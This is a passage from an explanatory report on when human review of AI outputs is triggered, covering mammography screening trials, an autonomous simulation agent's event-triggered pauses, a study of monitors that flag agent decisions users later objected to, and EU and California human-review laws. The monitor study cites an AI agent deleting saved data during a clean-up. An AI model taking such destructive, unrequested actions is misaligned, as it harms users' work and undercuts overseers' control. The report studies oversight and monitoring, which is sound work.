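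In the full trial, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard-reading group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) also report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. False positives did not rise significantly.

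AI-supported screening found more cancers, but the single readings might still have missed some that later caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so AI-supported screening met their standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

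AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The improvement did not extend to in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Screening still found more of these in the AI group (68, compared with 45 in the standard group). Some might never have caused harm, so some of the extra detections could lead to unnecessary treatment.

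The trigger for a second review was only one part of what the trial tested. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score for every mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas on those with scores of 8 to 10. These marks may explain much of the improvement, since fewer readings alone would be unlikely to find more cancers. Lång and colleagues also required anyone reading alone to have more than two years' experience. All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so another screening programme would need to test its own cut-off.

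The second reading was also not independent. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, which was normal practice in the region. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the AI influence the radiologists, hoping that a high score would make them look more closely and a low score would prevent false alarms. That worked in this trial, but it depends on the score being good. If the software gave a visible cancer a low score, only one radiologist would review the case, and the low score would reassure that radiologist.

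In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This outperformed ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI also detected at least about as many cancers in the trial as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, plausible range 1.00 to 1.09). The review advises against averaging the results of such trials with those of MASAI because they were designed to answer different questions.

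A high score can also trigger a different test instead of another look at the same image. An MRI, for example, can show a tumour that is invisible on a mammogram. In a third trial, ScreenTrustMRI, researchers invited women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). They randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either have an MRI or not. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the women who had the scan.

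Larger trials are under way, including one in England that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Hospitals may still save less time than they hope. The Norwegian study of radiologists' time found that replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce radiologists' total workload only slightly to moderately, because reading screening mammograms is a small part of their job.

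### Reviews triggered by events

AI systems that work for days without supervision need triggers too, since nobody can watch every step. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-MD*, built such a system for simulating how clay loses water as the air dries. A program that follows fixed rules runs each simulation, checks the results and decides whether to continue. It pauses for review after any of five events:

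- the results fail to settle down in the expected way
- the records of where a file came from conflict
- a run fails for an unknown reason
- the rules do not determine what to do next
- a batch ends for which someone has requested a review

A language model or a person then examines the evidence. The model can recommend an action but cannot start jobs or edit files, and it can change only one setting, the length of the next run. A person handles riskier decisions and any case where the model is unavailable or gives an invalid answer. The system also limits how often it calls the model and ignores repeated reports of the same error.

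The program completed 120 runs covering 15 combinations of clay and humidity, and only one combination needed review. The program had stopped that simulation at 60.1 million steps because it included steps inherited from an earlier simulation in the count, when the current one had taken only 18 million. People corrected the count and resumed the simulation from where it had stopped.

Wang, Yin and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 the evidence from this incident and one other, without telling it what had happened. It diagnosed both correctly. In the other incident, a file looked complete and had plausible labels, but it came from an early test and did not belong to the project. Like the 78-year-old's blood test, the file was genuine but unsuitable for the purpose. Two cases are too few to show how reliable the model is. A single review in 15 also doesn't prove that the other 14 were free of errors,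 because a mistake that triggers none of the five events goes unnoticed.

Written events work best when people know in advance what can go wrong. For open-ended work, a model could instead choose which decisions a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do*, using 100 real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something an AI agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They gave eight models only the part of each session before the objection and asked them to identify the decision the user should verify.

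The best score for identifying those decisions was about 0.52 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48 when the record showed each action with the request behind it and the agent's response, but this format made little difference for some other models. A monitor like this could add to a list of compulsory triggers, but it misses too much to replace one. Users' objections are an imperfect standard, because users can overlook bad decisions.

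### When the law requires a person to check

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second review for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, which excludes some of the uses where a mistaken identification could do most harm.

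The rule does not yet apply in December 2026. It was due to take effect in August, but an amending law, dated 27 July 2026 in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by that date will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

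Even once it applies, Article 14(5) will not cover recommendations about drug doses or loans. The word "separately" suggests that each person should reach their own conclusion, but the provision does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. This matters because nurses at the children's hospital could follow a two-person policy while almost never checking independently.

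Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer can still let software approve a claim. This makes sense for patients, because a wrongful denial harms them more than a wrongful approval.

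This kind of legal requirement ensures that a person signs the denial, but not that they would notice a mistake. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, a doctor could not open a patient's file, so the detection rate would be close to zero. To enforce the California law, regulators would need to look at how long reviewers spend on each claim, what they read and how often they overturn the software's decisions.
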